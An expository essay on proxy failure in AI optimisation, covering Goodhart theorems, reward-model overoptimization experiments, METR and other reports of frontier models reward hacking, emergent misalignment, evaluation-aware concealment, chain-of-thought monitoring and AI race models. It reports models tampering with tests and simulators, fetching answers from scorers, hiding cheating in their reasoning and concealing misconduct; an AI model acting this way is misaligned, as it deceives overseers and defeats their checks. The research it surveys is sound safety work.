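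The reviewers must also know how much each attribute currently matters, including those outside the proxy, and be able to add any of them to the proxy when its turn comes. As Neth points out, people generally use proxies because they can't measure some of what they value. If they could do what this method requires, they would hardly need a proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can even reach the best possible outcome if the system also holds everything outside the proxy constant between reviews, and if each new proxy pairs the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one. But a system would struggle to hold constant the many things that nobody has listed. They also note that the whole approach depends on the system not hindering people from changing its proxy.

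Neth offers a less demanding method, which he calls "chill optimization". People optimize the best proxy they have, stop when things start getting worse, and look for a better one. They only need to know whether life is getting better or worse overall. This won't reach the best outcome and may not even beat the starting point, but it avoids a long decline. Marklund and colleagues support stopping early with a result they call "Goldilocks' law". They prove that for any amount of information about what people want, however small, there is a proxy with that much information that does better than not optimizing at all, if it is optimized to some limited degree. The law does not guarantee that anyone will recognize the safe stopping point.

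Recognizing the harm could be hard even with honest reports. It may arrive years after the change that caused it, as with leaded petrol. Other things also affect how well life is going, so a bad year might be due to a drought, and the damage might go unnoticed in a good one. Neth grants that people who notice a decline may have legal or institutional reasons to carry on anyway. Chill optimization is probably the closest idea in this literature to what defenders of the gradualist argument have in mind, and it requires someone to know at nearly all times whether life is getting better or worse.

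### When the highest scores are mostly error

In the models so far, a proxy goes wrong by leaving something out. It can also go wrong because the scorer makes mistakes. Write the score as

$$U = V + X,$$

where $V$ is now the true value of an output and $X$ is the error. An output can have a high score because it is good or because the error happens to be large, and what matters is which of these explains the very highest scores.

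Suppose a system writes a million answers whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scorer's errors follow the same bell curve but are independent of the true values, the hundred answers with the highest scores have an average true value of about 2.8, so choosing by score works well. Now suppose the scorer is exactly right for 99.99 per cent of answers, but the other one in ten thousand hit a flaw that adds 100 points. The hundred or so highest scores all belong to answers that hit the flaw, and their average true value is about 0, so choosing by score is no better than choosing at random.

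That flaw is a simplified version of what statisticians call a heavy tail. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields outputs no better than average. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail, and there is no upper limit on how good an output can be, selecting for higher scores keeps yielding better outputs.

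When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually penalize it for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues, whose main concern is this safeguard, show that it may not help if errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave as before 999 times in 1,000 and on the remaining occasion produce an output that scores 10,000. Its average score would rise by about 10, but the penalty would be small because its behaviour had changed so little. The penalty stays small only if the original model already had some reasonable chance of producing such outputs, which a heavy tail ensures.

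The word "catastrophic" in the paper's title means something much milder than it does in discussions of human extinction. It refers to a model that achieves an enormous score but is no more useful than before training, so the effort is wasted. For optimization to do actual harm, high error has to come at the expense of true value, as it does when both compete for the same resources.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which predict human ratings. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The distributions of scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a model using it 1 per cent of the time would incur a large penalty and gain only a few hundredths of a point. They therefore found no sign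 of this failure in the models they tested, but they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

Light tails are not enough for safety either, because the reassuring result also requires error to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice it isn't. They give an example in which the scorer is right on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on middling answers. The most extreme scores then all go to middling answers, so optimization ends up selecting them. Other researchers have found that true quality falls when they optimize hard against reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are linked there too.

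Developers could cap the reward so that no single error counts for much, but a cap can create a new proxy problem. A stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

### Proxy failure outside AI

The term "proxy failure" comes from John and colleagues, whose 2024 article *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails* treats it as an inherent risk in all goal-oriented systems. They argue that selecting by an imperfect proxy creates pressure that makes the proxy a worse guide, although the failure is often only partial. For example, peahens that choose mates by tail size favour males with bigger tails whether or not those males are healthier. In nature this usually has limits, since a peacock that can't escape predators leaves few offspring. An institution that games its own measures may not reach such a limit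 for a long time.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim 2020) gives two examples that show the difference between falling short and doing harm. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the very tallest are unlikely to be the very best players, so a coach who selects only by height gets a worse team than he could have had, though no one becomes worse at basketball. In the second example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts to award marks for the number of questions. Students then ask pointless questions to earn marks, which uses up time the class needed for learning, and everyone learns less than before. The reward has changed the behaviour that made the number of questions an informative measure.

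Manheim's remedies include keeping the measure secret, choosing it at random, combining several measures, and choosing one only after people have acted. These make gaming harder because nobody knows exactly what to game. But people may regard a secret measure as unfair and stop trusting whoever applies it. Combining measures is also common in machine learning, but Neth notes that all the measures in a set can miss the same thing.

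Everything above assumes that people have a true objective for the proxy to miss. Manheim warns that they may not, because the members of a committee want different things or because a goal such as education covers several conflicting aims. In *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, a commentary on the article by John and colleagues, Fernández-Dols (2024) argues that most proxies are impossible translations of abstract goals into concrete measures, and that whether a proxy counts as a success depends on a society's willingness to keep up an illusion. That may be too sweeping, since some failures, such as blackouts, are real whatever people believe. But where he is right, chill optimization is harder, because people who disagree about what they are aiming for will also disagree about whether things are getting worse.

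### Dantzig's vinegar

A common-sense reply to all these models is that people notice absurd results and throw them out. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* makes this reply to the first of Christiano's 2019 stories, citing the mathematician George Dantzig's attempt to optimize his own diet. Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for solving a large class of optimization problems, in the late 1940s. He later ran it on an early IBM computer to find his best diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever came out. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar, so he removed vinegar from the list of foods. The next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and adopted a common-sense diet. The essay doesn't claim that any of its objections is decisive.

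In this real case, people used a powerful new optimizer to optimize a bad proxy and came to no harm. The case also suggests why the theorems might overstate the danger. They predict extreme results, with everything outside the proxy at its minimum, and extreme results are often easy to spot, just as people can tell they are hungry without measuring anything.

But Dantzig was in an unusually good position. He saw the diet before he ate it, and he could judge it without help because everyone knows roughly what a meal looks like. He could reject it without losing anything, since he could go back to eating normally and no rival was gaining an advantage by following it. The managers in Christiano's 2021 story have none of these advantages.

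The computer also went straight to the extreme answer. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the system reaches the extreme step by step, and each step looks much like the one before. If Dantzig's diet had started with a sensible dinner and added a spoonful of vinegar every week, it would not have become absurd in any single week. Gradual change removes some of the contrast that made this failure obvious, even though it is supposed to make failure safer.

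Marklund and colleagues describe a case in which the bad answer looks reasonable. A utility company has an AI system maintain the software for an electricity grid, and scores it on the number of outages and on periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because the grid shuts parts of itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI system loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid looks more reliable to managers until there is a catastrophic blackout. An engineer who read the code closely could catch this, but an executive who saw only the results would probably give the system more to do.

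Dantzig's repeated bans also never produced a good diet. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is a general problem. Designers can rule out any particular failure once they know about it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They make this precise for "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes and not the actions that led to them. For a fixed proxy to be safe in the hands of a highly capable system, they prove that the information it carries about what people want must satisfy

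$$\text{bits of information} \geq \frac{D}{p}.$$

Here $p$ is the greatest chance, averaged over the environments the system might face, that it could bring about any one outcome if it tried. $D$ grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Dividing by $p$ reflects the need for fallback plans, because the safe outcome the designer had in mind may turn out to be impossible.

How worrying this is depends on the numbers. Suppose that the lowest acceptable value is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the best, that optimizing an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.001, and that $p$ is one in a million. Then $D$ is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is far less than developers already use. Marklund and colleagues think the real figures are much more extreme. They define an outcome as the entire future record of what the system sees, which might take terabytes to specify,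 and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of such records. However, their main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, whereas people who have seen one unsafe grid can usually recognize another. They treat generalization only in a simplified form. The result also applies only to a proxy that the designer fixes in advance, and they leave open whether continual updating would avoid the problem.

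Updating the proxy depends on the person who checks the results, and Dantzig had another advantage here. His computer chose menus to satisfy a list of nutritional requirements, so his opinion of them didn't affect its calculations until he changed the list. A modern developer might well train a menu planner on whether customers accept its menus. That system would stop suggesting vinegar almost immediately and learn to suggest meals that look sensible. If those meals lacked a vitamin that nobody can taste, customers would find out when they fell ill.

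## Does proxy gaming grow gradually, and does it stay visible?

In the models described so far, damage builds up gradually because the theorists assumed that the world changes a little at a time. Only experiments can show whether trained AI systems behave this way. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI found smooth curves, while a group from Caltech and Berkeley found sudden jumps.

### A curve that rises and then falls

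An experimenter needs to know the truth to see a proxy diverge from it, and human ratings of many thousands of answers are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of human raters. Its scores counted as the truth by definition, so they called it the gold model. They trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher. They then optimized a language model against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and tracked the gold score as they went.

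They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. They measured how far behaviour had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. With the gold score $R$ set to zero at the start, they found

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

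Here $\alpha$ governs how quickly quality improves at first and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimization drags it down again. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ formula gives:

| Number of answers to choose from | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing the best of 24 million answers is then no better than taking the first one. But the gains shrink gradually before they turn into losses, so anyone who can see the gold score has plenty of notice. The curve was also predictable, as the formula that Gao and colleagues chose using values of $n$ up to 1,000 still held up to 60,000. As proxies got larger, $\beta$ fell smoothly enough that one could forecast where quality would peak.

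The curve has the same shape without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a model directly on preferences, using GPT-4's verdicts as the truth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original paper has no equally simple rule for the amount of preference data. With such a rule, developers could have estimated how much protection they get from collecting more ratings.

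Gao and colleagues also calculated what happens if developers gather fresh ratings and train a new proxy at regular intervals. With $k$ rounds, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta d \log k,$$

assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. This is good news for defenders of the gradualist argument, though the returns diminish. Going from 10 rounds to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10.

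In a real project, however, developers have no gold score. They see only the proxy score, which in these experiments kept rising after true quality had begun to fall. The set-up also leaves out the errors that human raters make, such as choosing an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They expected that more capable systems might, and warned that this could bring "phase changes" that break the smooth trends.

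### Sudden changes of strategy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained systems with nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings. They varied the systems' capability by making the networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger. In five cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of these it fell abruptly.

| Setting | Proxies tried | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
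|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the clearest case, cars join a motorway from a slip road. People want short journeys, but the proxy is average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept the merging car stopped on the slip road. If twenty cars drive at 22 metres per second while one of them merges, the average is 22. If that car stops and the other nineteen speed up to 25, the average rises to 23.75, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

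There is no useful halfway point between these strategies. A car that merges very slowly holds everybody up, so a capable enough system switches straight from one strategy to the other to raise its score. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and warn that extending the trend from the smaller networks would not have predicted it. Most of the proxies they tested correlated well with the true reward, so the shift was not a result of absurdly bad proxies.

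The evidence is narrower than four cases out of nine might suggest. Three come from traffic simulations. The fourth comes from the COVID simulation, where the proxy counted health and the economy but ignored political unpopularity. The larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward includes the unpopularity of acting before the public can see any danger, though many people would call it a success.

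Pan and colleagues also built alarms that compared a suspect system's actions with those of a smaller system that people had checked. Every alarm did worse than guessing, or only slightly better, on at least one of five tasks.

### Why the results differ

Gao and colleagues optimized one language model increasingly hard against a score, while Pan and colleagues trained increasingly large networks on a fixed score. Their results roughly agree where the experiments overlap. When Pan and colleagues varied the length of training in the Atari game, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model in both. But two sizes are too few to reveal a threshold, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed trends.

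The tasks also differ in whether behavior can change in small steps. An answer can become slightly longer or more flattering, and each small change can raise the score a little, but a car either merges or doesn't. Gaming probably grows smoothly while a system does more of the same thing, and jumps when the system becomes able to use a new strategy.

Averages can hide such jumps. Suppose a company uses an AI system for a thousand different jobs, and in each job cheating becomes worthwhile at a particular level of ability. If those levels vary enough, the total amount of cheating will rise smoothly as the system improves, even though cheating starts suddenly in each job. The smooth total is somewhat reassuring if all the jobs are minor, but much less so if one of them is running the power grid.

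### Reward hacking in frontier models

Nobody has a gold score for systems in use, so METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on finding the cheating directly. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models on software and research tasks. When it asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program, for instance, the model wrote one that fetched the correct answer from the scoring system and disrupted the timing so that it seemed to run almost instantly.

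METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. The model could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which may have made cheating easier and more obvious as an option. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

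The program that spun in circles in a racing game had no concept of a race, but when METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, it answered no every time. On one task, o3 planned to reward hack in 80 per cent of 20 runs, and changing the prompt made little difference. The rate was still 80 per cent with "Please do not cheat" added, 95 per cent when the prompt asked for methods the designer probably intended, and 70 per cent when it described the work as helping Alzheimer's researchers. Each run accounts for five percentage points, so the differences may be noise, but the rate was high with every prompt. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had attempted its tasks, even though they were paid for high scores.

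A year later, reward hacking interfered with one of the main measures of AI progress. METR gives models more than a hundred tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon, and as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, it normally counts cheating as failure. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) calculated the figure in three ways:

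| How METR scored the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

None of these is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data on several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as robust, and relied on other evidence to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same software. The gradualist argument assumes that people can tell how fast AI systems are improving, but here the gaming made the measurement they would use unreliable.

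Rogero (2026) collects other measurements in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI catastrophe. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its runs on an early version of one METR benchmark. An AI auditor used by the software company Cursor reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that the model had retrieved a known solution, instead of working it out, in 63 per cent of the successful ones. The research group Transluce classed nearly 2 per cent of a set of real coding sessions as severe cases of misreporting success or weakening checks.

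Rogero concludes that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways, but finds mixed evidence on whether they do it more often. In Cursor's figures, reward hacking generally becomes more frequent as capability rises, except among OpenAI's GPT models. A benchmark of impossible tasks shows a similar rise, except among Claude models, while SpecBench shows the opposite pattern. The popular view that gaming becomes a little more frequent with every new model therefore isn't well established, though the growth in sophistication is much clearer. The most serious example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

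A problem's difficulty may affect proxy gaming as much as the model's capability does. In *Coding or Cheating*, Gui (2026) gave coding models unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model looked for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, and some tried more specialized searches when simple ones failed. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments where the answers did leak.

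*Breaking Bad* (2026) describes a possible mechanism. The researchers used 1,774 short narratives about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which mentioned cheating, to find a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly. In three models, this pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated and rose before reward hacks. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the pattern, the amount of cheating also changed.

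If that holds more widely, a model may look honest as long as people give it work it can do. Developers will give better models harder work. The rate of gaming could then stay roughly constant across generations, as ability and difficulty rise together, or it could jump when a customer assigns a job well beyond the model's ability. A test that includes only tasks the model can do would not reveal either pattern.

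### Whether the fault stays contained

A small amount of cheating on programming tests matters more if it leads to other misbehaviour, and Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) is evidence that it may. The experiment examined what else changes when a model learns to reward hack during reinforcement learning. According to Rogero's summary, rates of other misbehaviour rose drastically, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow fault produces bad behaviour in situations the training did not cover.

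Anthropic then tried to remove the behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This worked in casual conversation but not in more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model mainly by chatting with it would have thought the problem was solved.

Another remedy, "inoculation prompting", worked better. It sounds perverse, because developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still exploit the score, but it is then following instructions, so training doesn't reward it for defying them. Developers can also see where their scoring is weak. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why this works, and that Anthropic recommends it only as one layer of defence. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns in its subtitle that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. The misbehaviour can disappear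 from ordinary tests and still return in particular circumstances.

The experiment involved a model that had learned to exploit its training, so it doesn't show that every model with a few bad habits will sabotage research. It matters to the gradualist argument because someone who looked only at the cheating on tests would have thought the problem was smaller than it was.

### Three things that "visible" can mean

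When people say that reward hacking is visible, they may mean any of these:

| What people know | Example | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| A type of fault exists | Coding models sometimes tamper with the tests that check their work | Whether it has happened in this program |
| An instance has occurred | An engineer finds the tampering in this program | How many others have gone unnoticed |
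| The total rate | 3 per cent of all programs contain such tampering | Which programs they are |

As of late 2026, this kind of proxy gaming is well known. Rogero recounts an example from OpenAI, which had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned them more, later models learned from their outputs, and the habit spread. It was easy to spot because goblins are out of place in most conversations. A slight bias towards reassuring people would have spread in the same way, and people would have been much less likely to notice.

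Instances are also often visible, though not to everyone. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol drew on incidents that OpenAI had found internally and shared in confidence. For a broader review earlier in 2026, four AI companies gave METR access to internal models and other non-public information (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). A developer and an outside evaluator can therefore know about an incident when regulators and customers, who might respond differently, do not.

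The total rate of reward hacking is the hardest to establish. In 2025 METR looked for reward hacks by checking for suspiciously high scores and by having another AI model read through the runs and flag likely cheating. On one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both methods found the same 2 cases, only the AI model found another 2, and only the score check found 1 more. METR concluded that its published figures might be significant underestimates.

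Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and they have a simple formula for it. Searching by high scores found 3 cases and the AI reader found 4, with 2 in common, so the estimated total is

$$\frac{3 \times 4}{2} = 6.$$

As the two methods together had found 5, this suggests that they missed about one more. The numbers are far too small for a reliable estimate, and the formula also assumes that the methods miss cases independently. If some hacks are subtle enough to escape both methods, the estimate will leave them out.

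Two public trackers now publish rates of proxy gaming. The Center for AI Safety released CheatBench in October 2026, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports rates from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 75 per cent for Gemini and 78 per cent for Grok. The security company Gray Swan published its own rates in December, which Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists as 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

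Cheating rates vary very widely between models on both trackers, which suggests that a high rate isn't inevitable and that developers can reduce it. The figures also differ between trackers, as expected when each averages over its own set of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats almost three times as often on one as on the other. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's tracker as 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. A rate of 0.8 per cent on such scenarios is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much of a customer's work the model will game, which depends on what the customer asks for and how hard it is.

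Like tests, detectors may work well on one collection of cases but not on another. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven public datasets to check this, and compares six language models as detectors. Until detectors perform consistently across sources, a fall in the number of detected cases will be hard to interpret.

### Testing cars and testing AI

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* explains the difficulty by comparing AI with cars. The gradualist argument is at its strongest here, and it holds for cars. Crash tests are a good guide to real crashes. Drivers try new cars on quiet roads, where a faulty steering wheel will probably show up. If a fault does slip through, it usually causes a few accidents and then a recall.

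It works partly because a car behaves the same way whether or not anybody is testing it. If developers change how they train an AI system and then see fewer deceptive incidents, the system may have become more honest or, as in Christiano's story, better at hiding. Karnofsky adds that it may have become better at judging when people would catch it, and be honest only then. His example is the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while rivals were failing drug tests. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had been doping throughout his career.

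Karnofsky concedes that the last possibility could still be useful, because good auditing would then prevent a lot of deception. Suppose, for example, that a system gains 1 point for a successful cheat and loses 9 for a detected one, so cheating raises its expected score only when the chance of detection is below 10 per cent. Suppose also that it has 1,000 opportunities to cheat, with chances of detection spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. If it cheats only when doing so raises its expected score, rather than at every opportunity, the number of cheats falls from 1,000 to 100, and the number people catch falls from about 500 to about 5.

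Cheating has fallen by 90 per cent, but detected cases have fallen by 99 per cent, so anyone judging by detected cases would underestimate the remaining cheating by a factor of ten. The remaining cheating is also concentrated where oversight is weakest, which is where a society would least want it.

This kind of selectivity would require what Ngo and colleagues call situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing what to do. A situationally aware system might recognize whether it was in a simulation and which errors its supervisors were looking for. It could then behave as intended most of the time and exploit the score only where it predicted that nobody would notice.

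A system can hide unwanted behaviour during evaluation without planning to. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment with digital organisms, which are small programs that reproduce and mutate. The programs evolved to detect when researchers were evaluating them, stop the unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards. Selection was enough to produce this, because programs that showed the behaviour during evaluation did not survive.

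Language models have at least some of what a selective system would need. Training on human feedback makes them tend to match their answers to a supervisor's stated opinions. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

METR nevertheless drew a fairly reassuring conclusion from this. Sol's misbehaviour was overt and OpenAI had caught and reported it, so OpenAI would probably also have caught something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But the same reasoning means that METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It adds that outsiders can't settle the matter by testing a model before release, and would need deep access to the developer's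 internal systems. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report, though METR says that it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result.)

Human review also has limits, even when nothing is deliberately hidden. METR found some cases easy to recognize because the model described its strategy openly, but others required familiarity with the task and a close reading of the code. Some were ambiguous. In one task, o3 often tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed the testers had supplied. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it isn't obvious whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating. METR expects the line between a clever solution and a cheat to become harder to draw as models improve.

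### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This gives evaluators evidence that crash testers never had, because a model may write plainly that it is about to cheat. Models often did this in METR's 2025 tests. METR wrote instructions for an AI classifier to look for reward hacking in the reasoning, and OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3. METR reviewed the 15 queries that the classifier rated most suspicious and confirmed that the reasoning concerned reward hacking.

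A model's written reasoning can be useful to a monitor even if it is incomplete or untrue. In experiments that METR (2025) describes, models received clues to the answers. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used it. This is encouraging because complicated misconduct should require more written reasoning than simple misconduct.

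Developers can easily make a model's chain of thought unreliable as evidence of cheating. If they penalize the model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may keep cheating without mentioning it. METR cited early evidence of this in 2025 and suggested that developers use detected hacks to fix the scoring system instead of penalizing the model. A year later, it praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought.

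Even without such training, a model's written reasoning may not reveal gaming. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports on four fairly small models that learned to game coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Instructions against gaming delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. Although nobody had rewarded the models for concealment, their written reasoning often hid or disguised what the code did.

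In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, which The Stack quotes, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial". But Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

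These results may just mean that Astra behaves better. OpenAI notes that its evidence about monitoring comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, which differs from a model doing so unprompted. But if the flags depended even partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning, some of the drop could reflect the decline in monitorability. This is Karnofsky's problem in a real system, and OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought. Measuring internal activity, as *Breaking Bad* does, is one candidate, but results from three models in a research setting are far from showing that it would be a dependable alarm.

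Some safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent its design set. They feared other companies would copy the new architecture and extend it until people could no longer follow their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because even if OpenAI went no further, "others might".

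## Why would competitors tolerate gaming they know about?

Suppose a company finds that its new coding model sometimes tampers with the tests that check its work. Engineers could repair the scoring and retrain the model in three months, but a rival plans to release a similar product in six weeks. The company would rather sell a model that doesn't tamper with tests, but it may sell this one anyway. The third gradualist claim, that people correct gaming once they see it, depends on how often companies sell such models anyway and on whether anyone can overrule them.

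### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

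A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ it doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ losing is as bad as a disaster. The parameter $\mu$ sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions, and when it is large, skipping them seldom changes who wins.

Take five teams with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, and suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All five start at full safety, with a one-in-five chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by 0.1/2, or 0.05, and since winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, it gains 0.05. The price is an extra 0.1 chance of disaster, but only if this team wins, so on average it costs 0.02. Cutting safety therefore pays. The other teams do the same, and as safety falls, winning becomes worth less. The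 cuts stop paying when

$$0.05 \times s = 0.02,$$

which gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 per cent chance of disaster. With only two teams, each would win half the time, so the same cut would cost 0.05 and gain nothing overall. Both would stay at full safety. In general, when teams know nothing about capabilities, they settle at $s = \mu/(en)$, or at full safety if that number is above 1.

In this model, all five teams see the risk clearly and still don't correct it. Each could expect a value of 0.2 at full safety but can expect only 0.08 after the cuts, so the race leaves them all worse off by their own standards. But a team that restored its precautions alone would lose more from its lower chance of winning than it gained from the added safety.

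### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu = 2$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 1$ | Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | Five teams, $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
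| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With $\mu = 6$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

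More surprisingly, knowledge increases the danger. Suppose two teams have $e = 1$ and both know that one leads by 0.3. If the leader kept its safety at 0.5, the other team could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.2, which would give it nearly a 20 per cent chance of success instead of none. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.3 before its rival gives up, and teams that know they are closer than this cut their safety even further.

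Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in a race, but have more reason to take risks when they learn they are close. In a summary of the work, Emery-Xu and colleagues add that public knowledge can stop a state from wrongly believing it is behind and starting a dangerous race.

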